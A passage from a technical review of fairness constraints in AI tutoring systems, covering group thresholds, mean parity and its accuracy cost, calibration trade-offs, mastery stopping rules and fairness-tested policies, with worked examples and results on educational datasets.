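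Separate thresholds for men and women avoided this problem because they kept the order of applicants within each group. They could also make the two admission rates nearly equal with less than 1% further loss of accuracy, whereas the constrained model could not raise women's rate above 77.6% of men's. Lipton and colleagues prove that group thresholds are the most accurate way to achieve parity, even when the number of places is limited. The proof assumes that the probability estimates are correct, which is least likely for groups with little data.

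A tutoring model trained without income data to give poorer students more help might give more help to students with old tablets. A poor student with a new tablet would then get less help than a richer student with an old one.

Lipton and colleagues also recommend keeping estimates separate from decisions, because constraining the estimates makes their meaning unclear. For a tutor, this suggests keeping the learner model as accurate as possible and constraining the tutoring policy. A constrained policy can give a student more help without misrepresenting what the student knows.

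A background variable can therefore be a predictive feature, part of a fairness constraint, both, or neither. The table shows the four possibilities for first language.

| | No constraint on first language | Constraint on first language |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a predictive feature** | The tutor uses only students' answers, and nobody compares the groups | The tutor uses only students' answers, but its developers make sure that it overlooks mastered skills equally often in each language group |
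| **Predictive feature** | The tutor uses first language to improve its estimates, whatever the effect on each group | The tutor uses first language to allow for misread questions, and must also bring each language group up to a minimum level |

Liu and colleagues propose the combination at the bottom right. The top right shows the compromise that Baker and colleagues called promising, which uses background in the training constraint but not as an input.

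### Four kinds of constraint

The constraint itself can take at least four forms, which require different information.

| Constraint | Condition | Information needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average predictions (mean parity) | The average mastery estimate is the same in both groups | Estimates and group labels |
| Equal error rates | The tutor misses real mastery, and wrongly declares mastery, equally often in both groups | Decisions, group labels and a measure of true mastery |
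| Floor | The average outcome in each group reaches a set minimum | Outcomes and group labels |
| Equal responses to swapped backgrounds | The tutor responds in the same way when only the student's background changes | A way to rerun the tutor with a different background |

Mean parity is the easiest to check because it needs no information about what students know. That is also its main weakness, since a developer can satisfy it by moving the estimates together without changing what students know. How much accuracy this loses depends on the size of the gap.

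#### Floors

The idea of a floor comes from Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell's *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They object that equality constraints reward levelling down, which means making better-off groups worse off. They propose "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach a certain level, for example in the share of true cases that a model detects. Lowering one group's rate does not help a model meet such a constraint.

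Mittelstadt and colleagues compared the approaches on census data, using a model that predicted high incomes less often for women than for men. The usual method of enforcing demographic parity raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Setting a high enough minimum rate raised women's rate to the men's level without lowering the men's, but reduced overall accuracy more. A lower minimum gave women the same rate as the usual method and preserved more accuracy, but left a gap between women and men. They say that choosing between these results requires a judgement about harm in the particular case.

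Unlike a floor on what students can do at the end of the course, a floor on how often the tutor declares mastery would encourage it to end practice early for the group that is behind. Researchers have tested floors for tutoring policies in simulation.

#### Swapped backgrounds

A constraint based on swapping a student's background applies to individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. It is hard to decide what else would have been different. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that anyone who applies the definition must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one.

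A paired test changes only the student's stated first language and leaves their answers as they were. A broader test would also change whatever the first language had affected, such as the number of questions the student misread. Kizilcec and Lee note that the broader test depends on a valid causal model, which researchers must usually build from observational data. They add that educational software has an advantage because it can assign some help at random and so measure its effects.

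Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the causal definition adds little, because any algorithm that satisfies it also satisfies demographic parity, and any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy it. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. The modification matters because an algorithm can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose a tutor gives hints to the slower half of group A and the faster half of group B. Both groups get hints at the same rate, but every student would be treated differently if their group were swapped and their speed relative to the group stayed the same.

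Rosenblatt's argument does not apply to paired tests. A tutor that ignores stated backgrounds passes every paired test, but its average estimates for two groups can still differ because the groups give different answers.

### Why parity and error conditions conflict

Some of these constraints are incompatible with each other when groups differ in their base rates, the share of students who have actually mastered a skill. For example, the perfectly accurate tutor described earlier satisfied equalised odds but violated demographic parity.

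Suppose 60% of group A and 45% of group B have mastered a skill. Let *y* be the average estimate for students who have mastered it and *x* the average for those who have not. If the estimates are equally good for both groups in this sense, *x* and *y* are the same in A and B. The average estimates are then:

- group A: 0.60*y* + 0.40*x*
- group B: 0.45*y* + 0.55*x*

The averages differ by 0.15 × (*y* − *x*). With *y* = 0.8 and *x* = 0.3, they are 0.60 and 0.525. They can be equal only if *y* = *x*, meaning the tutor gives students who know the skill the same average estimate as students who don't. Mean parity would therefore require either unequal treatment of students with the same knowledge or a useless learner model.

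Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a less obvious conflict. They add the requirement of calibration within each group, which makes each group's average estimate equal to its base rate, so:

- 0.60*y* + 0.40*x* = 0.60
- 0.45*y* + 0.55*x* = 0.45

The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction or equal base rates, a learner model cannot be calibrated in both groups while giving the groups equal average estimates among students who know a skill and equal average estimates among students who don't. The result does not depend on how anyone computes the estimates, so it applies to teachers as well as to software. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes a difficult choice for the people affected, who can have predictions that mean the same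 thing for each group or equal error rates, but not both.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that even satisfying all the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. A tutor's estimates should become more accurate as it collects more answers, so the conflict is likely to be sharpest at the start of a course.

Which condition to give up depends partly on why the groups appear to differ. Kizilcec and Lee describe two opposing assumptions. One is "what you see is what you get", meaning that the measurements reflect what students can do. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that measured differences between groups come from something other than ability. If group B scores lower only because its members misread the questions, more equal estimates would be more accurate. If group B has had less teaching, the difference in knowledge is real even if the groups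 have the same ability, and equal estimates would hide group B's need for more help.

Floors on learning outcomes are easier to combine with accurate estimates, because they constrain what the tutor does with an estimate. They can instead fail because there isn't enough help for students to reach them.

### Dividing forty help slots

Suppose a school has 100 students, 50 in group A and 50 in group B, and 40 slots for extra help, with at most one per student. Average mastery is 0.60 in A and 0.45 in B. A slot raises a student's mastery by 0.20 in A and by 0.15 in B. If A gets *n* slots and B gets the other 40 − *n*, the new averages are:

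- group A: 0.60 + 0.20*n*/50
- group B: 0.45 + 0.15(40 − *n*)/50

| Rule | Slots for A | Slots for B | Average in A | Average in B | Gap | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the overall average | 40 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.605 |
| Give equal shares | 20 | 20 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.595 |
| Maximise with a floor of 0.54 for B | 10 | 30 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.590 |

Maximising the average gives every slot to group A, which was already ahead, and doubles the original gap of 0.15. This happens although the rule doesn't use background, because the students who gain most from a slot are all in group A. Even equal shares widen the gap slightly, since students in A gain more from each slot.

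The floor raises B's average by 0.09 compared with the first rule and lowers the overall average by 0.015. The ratio of the loss to the gain, 1/6, is the multiplier *λ* for this problem. Raising the floor by another 0.01 would lower the overall average by about 0.0017. A school can use this figure to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

The multiplier also shows why Agarwal and colleagues need a mixture of models. If the school added a bonus of *λ* for each point of progress in B, all 40 slots would go to A for any *λ* below 1/6 and to B for any *λ* above 1/6. To meet the floor exactly, the school has to combine the two allocations, for example by giving all the slots to A a quarter of the time and to B three quarters of the time.

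The highest floor the school could guarantee for B is 0.57, which would take all 40 slots and still leave a gap of 0.03. The school could therefore make the groups exactly equal only by teaching group A less. A looser limit on the gap, such as 0.15, has a similar flaw, because the school could meet it by cancelling the extra help for everyone. A floor of 0.54 would rule that out.

Group A gets 30 fewer slots under the floor than under the first rule, and those slots go to students in group B. This is not the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise, because they accept a loss to one group when it is necessary to help another, as it can be when a resource is scarce. By contrast, giving group A less accurate estimates of what its students know would not free any resources for group B.

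The example treats the members of each group as identical. In a real school, some students in A would know less than many students in B, and giving help to the students with the lowest mastery might serve both groups better than following a rule based on group averages. The school could then use the floor to check the results, without deciding any student's slot by background.

The school should also ask why students in B gain less. If they are still learning the language the help is given in, changing the help may be the better remedy. If bilingual helpers raised the gain in B from 0.15 to 0.20, meeting the floor would take only 23 slots. It would not lower the overall average, which would be 0.605 however the 40 slots were divided.

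### When different treatment is warranted

Few people would object to bilingual help, although it treats students differently because of a background variable. The economics of inequality of opportunity offers one way to separate such cases from unfair ones. It divides the causes of a result into circumstances, which a person cannot control, and effort. On this view, inequality from circumstances is unfair and should be corrected or compensated for.

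In *AI-fairness and equality of opportunity*, Marrero, Marrero and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction to pupils in Spain's Canary Islands. They predicted sixth-grade mathematics results from third-grade results and 12 circumstances, such as parents' education and the number of books at home. The father's education accounted for 27.5% of the third-grade inequality that circumstances explained, books at home for 27.4%, the mother's education for 16.1% and gender for less than 1%.

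The researchers then split each pupil's third-grade score into two parts:

score = score expected from circumstances + remainder

They called the remainder "effort" and used it alone to predict the later results. Only these predictions found top and bottom performers about equally often in each group. Models that used third-grade scores or circumstances missed more of the top performers from disadvantaged homes. Even the model without background variables did so, because circumstances had already affected the earlier scores.

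The label "effort" is too narrow for the remainder, which Marrero and colleagues acknowledge also contains circumstances they did not observe. These could include a long illness or a poor teacher. The data also lacked family information for between 20% and 40% of pupils in each grade and year.

The remainder might be useful for awarding a prize for achievement against the odds, but it would be a poor guide for a tutor. Suppose one student scores 40 where students from similar homes average 40, and another scores 60 where similar students average 70. Their remainders are 0 and −10, so the first student appears to be doing better, but that student still knows less mathematics and probably needs more help. A tutor has to respond to what students do and don't know, including gaps caused by their circumstances.

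The distinction is more useful for judging how a tutor responds. As with simpler wording, different treatment is easiest to justify when it removes an obstacle created by a student's circumstances, and hardest when it lowers the learning goal. For example, a screen reader lets a blind student work on the same equation as everyone else, whereas giving the student an easier equation because they are blind makes their disadvantage worse.

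The same adaptation can remove an obstacle in one lesson and do the student's work for them in another. Liu and colleagues show a tutor explaining one word problem to two invented students. Alex, who is good at English but finds mathematics hard, gets a narrative explanation. Blake, who is good at mathematics but reads slowly, gets a short one built on equations. Blake's explanation removes an obstacle if the lesson is about the mathematics. If the lesson is about turning stories into equations, the tutor has done the part he most needed to practise. Maghsudi and colleagues note that automatic summaries of textbooks can be crucial for students with learning disabilities. A summary helps such a student learn biology, but it would defeat the purpose of a reading lesson.

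A developer could write this distinction into a constraint by dividing each response into a task and a presentation. The task covers the goal, the difficulty and the steps left to the student, while the presentation covers vocabulary, format and extra time. When only the student's background changed, the task would have to stay the same, but the presentation could vary. Reading can belong to either part, as the example of Blake shows, so someone would have to decide what counts as the task for each kind of lesson.

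The tutor also needs to know who would benefit from a different presentation. Liu and colleagues had one language model simulate 35 tutoring conversations and another infer the student's profile from them. The second model identified the student's anxiety level every time but language proficiency only 60% of the time. A tutor that waits to notice a language difficulty may therefore miss it, and one that assumes a difficulty from a student's first language will often be wrong. Asking the student avoids both problems. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) lists doing no harm and letting people opt in among the important elements of treating groups differently ethically. A tutor could offer everyone simpler wording or a translation and let each student turn it on or off.

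## What it costs to remove group differences from predictions

If two groups really perform differently, requiring a model to give both the same average prediction (mean parity) makes it less accurate. In *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, Sosthène Hounzinhin, Ahmed Ratnani and Abdeladim El Akri calculate the minimum accuracy a model must lose and propose a way to estimate that loss before a developer deploys the change.

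### The minimum cost

The result covers models that predict from a student's record without being given the student's group. Suppose a model predicts the probability that the next answer will be correct. Researchers measure its error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Perfect predictions score 0, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

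Compared with the best possible prediction from the same record, removing the gap between the groups' average predictions adds at least this much squared error:

*p*₀*p*₁Δ² / *R*²

- *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two groups' shares of the students, which add up to 1.
- Δ is the gap between the groups' average predictions before the change.
- *R*² is the share of the variation in group membership that the record explains. It is 0 if the record reveals nothing about a student's group and 1 if it always identifies the group. If *q* is the probability, given the record, that a student belongs to group 1, then *R*² is the variance of *q* divided by *p*₀*p*₁.

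The proof has three steps:

1. The gap in a model's average predictions equals the covariance between its predictions and group membership, divided by *p*₀*p*₁. Because the model sees only the record, its predictions have the same covariance with *q* as with group membership. The gap is therefore zero exactly when the predictions are uncorrelated with *q*.
2. The best predictor's mistakes are uncorrelated with everything in the record, since otherwise it could use that information to improve. Any change to its predictions therefore adds the average squared size of the change to the error.
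3. The smallest change that removes the correlation is to subtract (Δ/*R*²)(*q* − *p*₁) from each prediction. The average square of this change is (Δ/*R*²)² × *p*₀*p*₁*R*², which simplifies to the formula.

A developer who removes only part of the gap pays much less, because the cost depends on the square of the part removed.

As Hounzinhin and colleagues acknowledge, the structure of this result comes from earlier work on mean-parity regression. In 2013, Calders and colleagues fitted linear models with limits on the difference between group averages. Wei and colleagues, in *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (2023), found the best predictor under mean parity for models that use the group as an input, and showed the same quadratic relationship. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) solves the problem for full demographic parity, which requires the groups to have the same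 distribution of predictions, not only the same average. The new paper adds an explicit minimum for the loss of accuracy with two groups when the model cannot see the group, and a procedure for estimating the loss from an actual correction.

### An example with equal groups

Suppose two groups are the same size, the gap in average predictions is 0.10, and *R*² is 0.10. Removing the gap adds at least 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10² / 0.10 = 0.025 to the squared error. Removing half the gap adds a quarter as much, or 0.00625.

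In this example Δ/*R*² is 1, so the correction subtracts *q* − 0.5 from each prediction. If a student has a 70% chance of belonging to the group that is ahead, based on their record, the prediction falls by 20 percentage points. At a 30% chance, it rises by 20 points. On average, predictions fall by five points in the group that is ahead and rise by five in the other, which closes the gap.

The typical change in an individual student's prediction is much larger, about 16 points. The record is a poor guide to group membership, so shifting the group averages slightly requires raising some predictions and lowering others within both groups. Some students in the group that is behind have records more typical of the other group, and their predictions fall. If the record always identified the group, the model could move every student's prediction by exactly five points, and closing the same gap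 would add only 0.0025.

As groups become harder to tell apart, the gap between their predictions shrinks, so the accuracy lost by removing it does not grow without limit. This loss can never exceed the variance of the original predictions, because a developer could always remove the gap by giving every student the same prediction.

How close the loss comes to that maximum depends on whether the information that predicts a student's group also predicts the student's answers. Hounzinhin and colleagues tested this with simulated data. When the same information predicted both, removing the gap destroyed nearly all of the model's predictive value, even though the record explained only 1% of the variation in group membership. When the two kinds of information were unrelated, removing the group signal did not reduce the model's predictive value.

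### Why the added error has a direction

Suppose one group of students answers 50% of questions correctly and another answers 60%. A model that predicts an average of 55% for both groups overestimates the first by five percentage points and underestimates the second by five.

A tutor that relies on these predictions will tend to give students who are behind too few hints if it offers hints when the predicted chance of success is low. It will also tend to pick exercises that are too hard for them if it aims for a target success rate, and to end their practice too early if it stops at a certain level of predicted mastery. For example, if a tutor gives hints when the predicted chance of success is below 50%, a student with a 45% chance would get a hint without the correction. If the student's record suggests a 40% chance of belonging to the group that is ahead, the correction in the example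 above would raise the prediction to 55%, and the student would get no hint.

Errors that vary randomly between exercises partly cancel out over a course, but these errors are one-sided and do not. PSCRF's overestimates of poor students in cognitive diagnosis were one-sided in the same way. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, consider overestimation the more serious mistake when predicting who will pass a course, because students wrongly predicted to pass may miss support.

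### A three-stage audit

In practice a developer does not know *q* and has to estimate each student's group from the data. Hounzinhin and colleagues propose an audit that uses different students at each stage:

1. **Fit.** The developer trains the prediction model and a second model that estimates a student's group from the same information.
2. **Announce.** On a separate set of students, the developer calculates the correction, its expected cost and a confidence interval. The audit abstains if there is no detectable gap, if the group model has no detectable information about the group, or if the estimated cost changes too much when the group model is refitted.
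3. **Test.** The developer applies the correction to new students, measures the actual cost, and checks that no more than 20% of the gap remains in either direction.

The developer needs to know students' backgrounds for the audit, but the finished correction uses only their records.

The reported cost applies only to that correction and may be higher than necessary. In one constructed example, a group model that did not account for a combination of two facts produced a correction with a cost of 1.0, twice the minimum. Hounzinhin and colleagues point out that a developer could get the same estimate by trying the correction on the second set of students. The audit's advantages are its confidence interval, its rules for abstaining and its final check on new students.

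#### Results on Eedi

The researchers applied the audit to a deep knowledge-tracing network that predicted pupils' next answers on Eedi, a mathematics platform. The network had no data on family income, but its average predictions were 4.8 points lower for pupils eligible for financial support than for other pupils. The actual difference in correct answers was 8.2 points.

They repeated the audit with five different divisions of the school classes, and the estimate passed each time. The announced cost ranged from 0.018 to 0.023, and the measured cost from 0.017 to 0.027, with an average of 0.021. Each measured cost fell within its announced interval, but the intervals were one to two times as wide as the cost, so they gave only its rough size. In one division the correction also overshot, reversing about a fifth of the gap. The five divisions shared pupils, so they are not five independent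 confirmations.

The correction made the network much worse at ranking answers. In a closely related run with the same average increase of 0.021, AUC fell from 0.719 to 0.642. This drop of 0.077 is more than three times the largest difference in AUC that Dang and colleagues found between income groups on Eedi.

The researchers compared this correction with three other ways of removing the gap:

| Change to the network | Share of predicted gap left | Extra Brier score | Change in AUC |
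|---|---|---|---|
| Erase group information from the hidden state | 61% | 0.008 | −0.026 |
| Erase it separately for each upcoming skill | 43% | 0.010 | −0.034 |
| Retrain with a penalty for the gap | 3% | 0.022 | −0.096 |
| Correct the final predictions | 3% | 0.021 | −0.077 |

Erasing group information from the hidden state left most of the gap because the network also uses the skill tested by the next question, and the two groups of pupils tend to get questions on different skills. A developer who inspected only the hidden state could wrongly conclude that the gap had gone. The first two methods increased prediction error less mainly because they removed less of the gap. When the researchers scaled back the correction of the final predictions to leave as much of the gap as the first method, it added only 0.003 to the error.

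Removing the gap between groups from a network's predictions may reduce accuracy more when the network is more accurate to begin with. For pupils with long records, the researchers gave the network 25, 50 or 100 earlier answers. With more answers, its AUC rose from 0.711 to 0.746, and the reduction in AUC from removing the gap grew from 0.031 to about 0.035. The network also predicted more of the real gap when it had more evidence of what pupils knew.

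#### When the audit abstained

On data from the homework system ASSISTments, the audit abstained in all five divisions. The groups were higher- and lower-performing schools, so this tested the method, not a background variable. The group model carried no detectable information about schools outside its training data, the estimated costs were unstable, and four of the five divisions had no detectable gap to remove.

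Abstaining was the right decision, because in one division the correction would have raised the Brier score by 0.26. That increase is larger than the entire score of a model that always predicts 50%, which is 0.25. Some corrected predictions fell below 0 or above 1, and limiting them to that range would still have left an increase of 0.16.

#### Tests of the formula on three datasets

Hounzinhin and colleagues tested the formula on all three datasets, using linear models that predict a running measure of each student's performance. They did not run the full audit on OULAD, the Open University data. The last column of the table compares the cost with the maximum, which is the cost of giving every student the same prediction.

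| Groups | *R*² | Cost from the formula | Cost for new students | Share of maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments, school performance | 0.030 | 0.0438 | 0.0437 | 85% |
| Eedi, financial support | 0.017 | 0.0592 | 0.0593 | 95% |
| OULAD, neighbourhood deprivation | 0.016 | 0.0245 | 0.0246 | 79% |
| OULAD, disability | 0.004 | 0.0185 | 0.0187 | 60% |
| OULAD, gender | 0.060 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 | 7% |

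The formula closely matched the measured loss in accuracy. These losses can't be compared with the 0.021 for single answers, because a running measure changes slowly and is much easier to predict.

The accuracy lost by removing a gap in predictions depends on more than the size of the gap. The gaps for gender and disability were similar (0.024 and 0.029), but removing the disability gap reduced accuracy eight times as much. The information that distinguished disabled students from others was closely tied to their scores, unlike the information that distinguished men from women.

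The researchers also removed group information from models of how students' performance changes over time. On OULAD, students from deprived areas finished 4.8 points behind the others. The original model predicted a gap of 4.7 points, and the altered model predicted almost none. The altered model's one-step error was about 11 times the original's, but this ratio exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because the original model was nearly perfect in weeks when no new score arrived. In weeks with a new score, the error rose by about 70%.

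On Eedi, removing the single direction in the model's data that best separated the two groups of pupils raised the error from 0.0080 to 0.0677. Removing the four directions along which the data varied least raised it only to 0.0081, so the loss of accuracy did not come from making the model smaller.

Adjusting separately for each group kept the predictions accurate, with a predicted gap of 4.9 points between more and less deprived students. Hounzinhin and colleagues recommend this approach and would apply fairness requirements to the tutor's decisions instead of its predictions. They examined decisions in a simulator but did not test a tutor with real students.

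### Studies that find little or no trade-off

Other studies report that developers can reduce unfairness at little cost. Opoku and colleagues used OULAD to predict whether 25,690 students would pass a course, counting those who withdrew as having failed. They tried four remedies:

- reweighting, as in the Eedi and MATHia studies;
- suppression, which leaves the background variable out of the model;
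- the "disparate impact remover", which adjusts the inputs so that each has the same distribution in every group;
- calibrated equalised odds, which adjusts the finished predictions to bring the groups' error rates closer together.

They measured fairness mainly by the difference in true positive rates between groups, and accuracy by balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of passing and failing students that the model identifies correctly. Most of the remedies narrowed the group differences while keeping balanced accuracy near 0.78. For age, neighbourhood deprivation and disability, calibrated equalised odds lowered accuracy and left larger differences between groups. The recall rates reported for the uncorrected model imply a balanced accuracy of about 0.745, so the figures are too inconsistent to rule out small losses in accuracy.

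*Debiasing Education Algorithms* (Idowu, 2023) reviewed 12 studies and concluded that education has no strict trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Five of the studies directly support this conclusion, but two of those five did not test a method that narrowed a group gap. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec's American dropout study only compared models with and without background variables. Gardner and colleagues compared existing types of dropout model on 44 online courses. Their most accurate model had an AUC of 0.715 and an ABROCA of 0.028. Their fairest model by ABROCA (0.018) was also the least accurate, with an AUC of 0.558, so it could barely predict who would drop out and had little opportunity to predict it better for one group.

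The other three studies provide stronger evidence. Sha and colleagues tested 11 ways of balancing the training data, and eight improved fairness in at least two of three tasks. Methods that added examples often improved accuracy as well. In an earlier study led by Sha, training on equal numbers of forum posts from each group made most classifiers fairer without making them less accurate. Wang and colleagues removed gender information from a system that recommends college majors, which made its recommendations more accurate and less dependent on gender. However, when more than 200 students tried both versions, they preferred the biased one.

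A sixth study in the review supports the opposite conclusion. Jiang and Pardos predicted course grades and found that the method that most often had the best accuracy was also the least fair. Adversarial training gave the fairest results with only a small loss of accuracy.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of fairness. Three of the five studies used ABROCA. A model can improve its ABROCA score by predicting better for the group it serves worst, so fairness and accuracy can rise together. Mean parity, by contrast, can rule out even a perfect model.

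The measure of accuracy also matters. Balanced accuracy stays the same when a prediction changes but remains on the same side of the threshold. If a passing student's predicted chance of success falls from 80% to 60%, the prediction still counts as correct, but its squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.16. Such a change could affect a tutor that uses probabilities to choose between a hint and a harder exercise.

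Some methods lose little accuracy because they use each student's group. The disparate impact remover, for example, uses it to adjust the inputs. On Eedi, a model with income data could raise every prediction for disadvantaged pupils by about six points and lower the others by about two. By the formula with *R*² = 1, closing the full 8.2-point gap in this way would add only about 0.0013 to the Brier score, compared with 0.021 for the correction without income data. But the tutor would then overestimate disadvantaged pupils by about six points on average, so the small loss of overall accuracy does not show that the correction is harmless to them.

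The same kind of correction can also reduce accuracy more on some datasets than on others. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) compared ordinary models with ones that satisfy a causal definition of fairness. Accuracy on OULAD stayed about the same. In data on American law students, squared error rose from 0.72 to 0.82 for linear regression and from 0.50 to 0.57 for a random forest. Error also rose sharply in a set of school mathematics results.

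Finally, the formula measures the loss relative to the best possible predictor, but real models often make avoidable mistakes. If two groups succeed 50% and 60% of the time but a model predicts 45% and 65%, halving the predicted gap makes the model more accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax, notes that accuracy and equal errors must conflict if nobody can improve predictions for the worst-served group, because the only way to equalise errors is then to make predictions worse for the other groups. Researchers have avoided this conflict by collecting more data or accounting for bias in their existing data. *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?* found that changing the racial mix of the training data shifted mistakes between false positives and false negatives in each group of students, which could help narrow racial gaps while preserving accuracy.

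The effect on accuracy also depends on which students the starting model overestimates. According to AERA's *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased* (2024), common models underestimated Black and Hispanic students' chances of succeeding in college and overestimated those of White and Asian students. Bringing the groups' average predictions closer together could correct some of that error. The Eedi network already predicted a smaller gap than the real one, so the same change made its predictions worse.

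### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these estimates of lost accuracy treat the recorded outcome as correct. If the record understates what one group knows, a model's measured accuracy can fall even as its predictions get closer to what students actually know.

Suppose 60% of the students in each of two equal-sized groups know a skill. On a wordy test of that skill, 60% of the first group succeed but only 50% of the second, because its members misread some questions. Raising every prediction for the second group by ten percentage points would add 0.005 to the mean squared error measured against the test results. But the average prediction for each group would then match the share of its students who know the skill, so the apparent loss of accuracy would come entirely from the faulty test.

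*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes a simulation in which researchers trained models on biased data and gave fairness more and more weight. As fairness increased, AUC fell on equally biased test data but rose on test data from a simulated world without the bias. Test data that the researchers had corrected for the bias gave a similar result to the unbiased data, but in a real school nobody knows the unbiased outcomes needed to check such a correction.

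The case for parity is weaker when the record is accurate but the circumstances behind it were unfair. *Differential Fairness* describes how poverty, racism, chronic stress and poor access to healthcare can lower students' academic performance. This is a strong reason for a university not to treat past performance as a pure measure of merit, but a tutor still has to teach what a student has missed, whatever the cause.

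A performance gap between groups may come partly from misreading and partly from a difference in knowledge. If misreading accounts for four points of a ten-point gap, removing all ten from the predictions would overestimate the lower-scoring group's knowledge by six points. A developer could estimate the effect of misreading by giving the same students questions on the same skill with and without long text, then correct only for that effect.

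## Constraints on exercises, practice and help

A developer can also apply the fairness constraint to a tutor's tutoring policy rather than its predictions. This may still be needed when the predictions are accurate, because a tutor can predict two groups' answers equally well and still teach one group much less.

### Stopping practice too early

In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) used simulated students to show how a tutor can fail slower learners. They call an outcome equitable if different groups end up with the same knowledge, even if some students need longer to get there. The simulated students learned a single skill in the all-or-nothing way that Bayesian knowledge tracing assumes. None of them knew the skill at the start, and the chances of a lucky guess and of a slip were both 20%. Slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill on each attempt, and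 fast learners had a 30% chance.

The researchers then fitted one model to a mixture of both kinds of student. The fitted values were a 9.6% chance of learning from each attempt and a 7.1% chance of knowing the skill at the start. If a slow learner answers the first four questions correctly, the mixed model puts the probability of mastery at 0.97 and ends practice. A model with the correct values for slow learners puts it at 0.84 and requires a fifth correct answer.

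The table shows how many students had not learned the skill when practice ended, and how many unnecessary questions the others answered after learning it.

| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Unnecessary questions (slow / fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| A correct model for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
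| Three correct answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Five correct answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

Even the mixed model was much fairer than giving every student the same number of questions, which would have required about 46 unnecessary questions per student to make the gap as small.

Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that slow learning could represent disadvantage, such as poor earlier teaching. But the sizes of these gaps are not estimates for real schools. The simulated fast learners were six times as likely as the slow ones to learn from an attempt, while research on real practice data has found much smaller differences in learning rates.

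There is some evidence of the same pattern in real students. Corbett and Anderson, who introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in 1994, found that students who made many errors received more practice than others but still less than they needed. They also found that these students did worse on the test than the model predicted. Khan Academy later tried requiring ten correct answers in a row, and students who had taken longer to reach ten were more likely to get the next question wrong.

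### Accurate predictions and unequal learning

Corbett and Anderson adjusted the model to each student, which improved its predictions of test scores. In later experiments, weaker students still scored lower, although nearly everyone had mastered the material by the model's estimate. Doroudi and Brunskill explain that the model may be wrong about how people learn.

They tested this with students who improved gradually. The chance of a correct answer on attempt *i* followed the additive factor model:

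Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* + *γi*)))

Here *θ* is the student's ability, adjusted for the difficulty of the skill, and *γ* is the learning rate, which was 0.05 for slow learners and 0.1 for fast ones. Bayesian knowledge tracing does not represent partial mastery, so when the researchers fitted it to these students, their many remaining mistakes counted as slips and the estimated slip probability was 41%. "Mastery" therefore meant only a 59% chance of answering correctly. When the tutor ended practice, fast learners had a 60% chance of getting the next question right and slow learners had a 49% chance. Fitting a separate model to each group lowered these figures to 56% and 45% and left the gap unchanged.

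A tutor that used the additive factor model and re-estimated each student's ability and learning rate after every answer brought both groups to about 96%. It also worked for the all-or-nothing learners, but gave the slow ones an average of 19 unnecessary questions and the fast ones about 10.

A stricter definition of equity also counts this wasted time, requiring a tutor to teach every student all the skills in as few exercises as possible. The researchers who proposed it simulated two groups learning 20 skills and found a knowledge-tracing model with an AUC of 0.67 for both groups. A tutor using the model ended practice after about 60 exercises, when one group had learned 75% of the skills and the other only 29%. An audit that compared only AUC would have missed this gap.

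Giving each group its own correct model made the AUCs unequal, at 0.67 and 0.74, but both groups then learned 96% of the skills. The group that had been behind needed 308 exercises, and the other needed 105. AUC does not measure whether the tutor ended practice at the right point.

The same researchers built a tutor that used a student's answers on early skills to work out how fast the student learned. Slow and fast learners both mastered about 97% of the 20 skills. Fast learners needed 120 exercises, compared with 170 under a single mixed model. The tutor used no background variables, but the researchers gave it the correct values for both kinds of learner, which a real developer would have to estimate.

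### Testing a policy before using it

Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, introduced RobinHood, an algorithm that returns a policy only if the policy passes a fairness test. It is a contextual bandit that learns "offline", from records of past students. The developer writes a condition in the form *g* ≤ 0, for example:

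*g* = |average score of girls − average score of boys| − 0.05

The developer also chooses an acceptable risk of error, *δ*, such as 5%. RobinHood then works in three steps:

1. It splits the records in two. In the experiments, 40% of the training records went to choosing a policy and 60% to testing it.
2. It searches for the policy with the best expected results among those likely to pass the test. It widens its margins of error at this stage, so that it does not pick a policy that would pass only by luck.
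3. It uses the other records to calculate an upper limit for *g* that is correct with probability of at least 1 − *δ*. If this limit is zero or below, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

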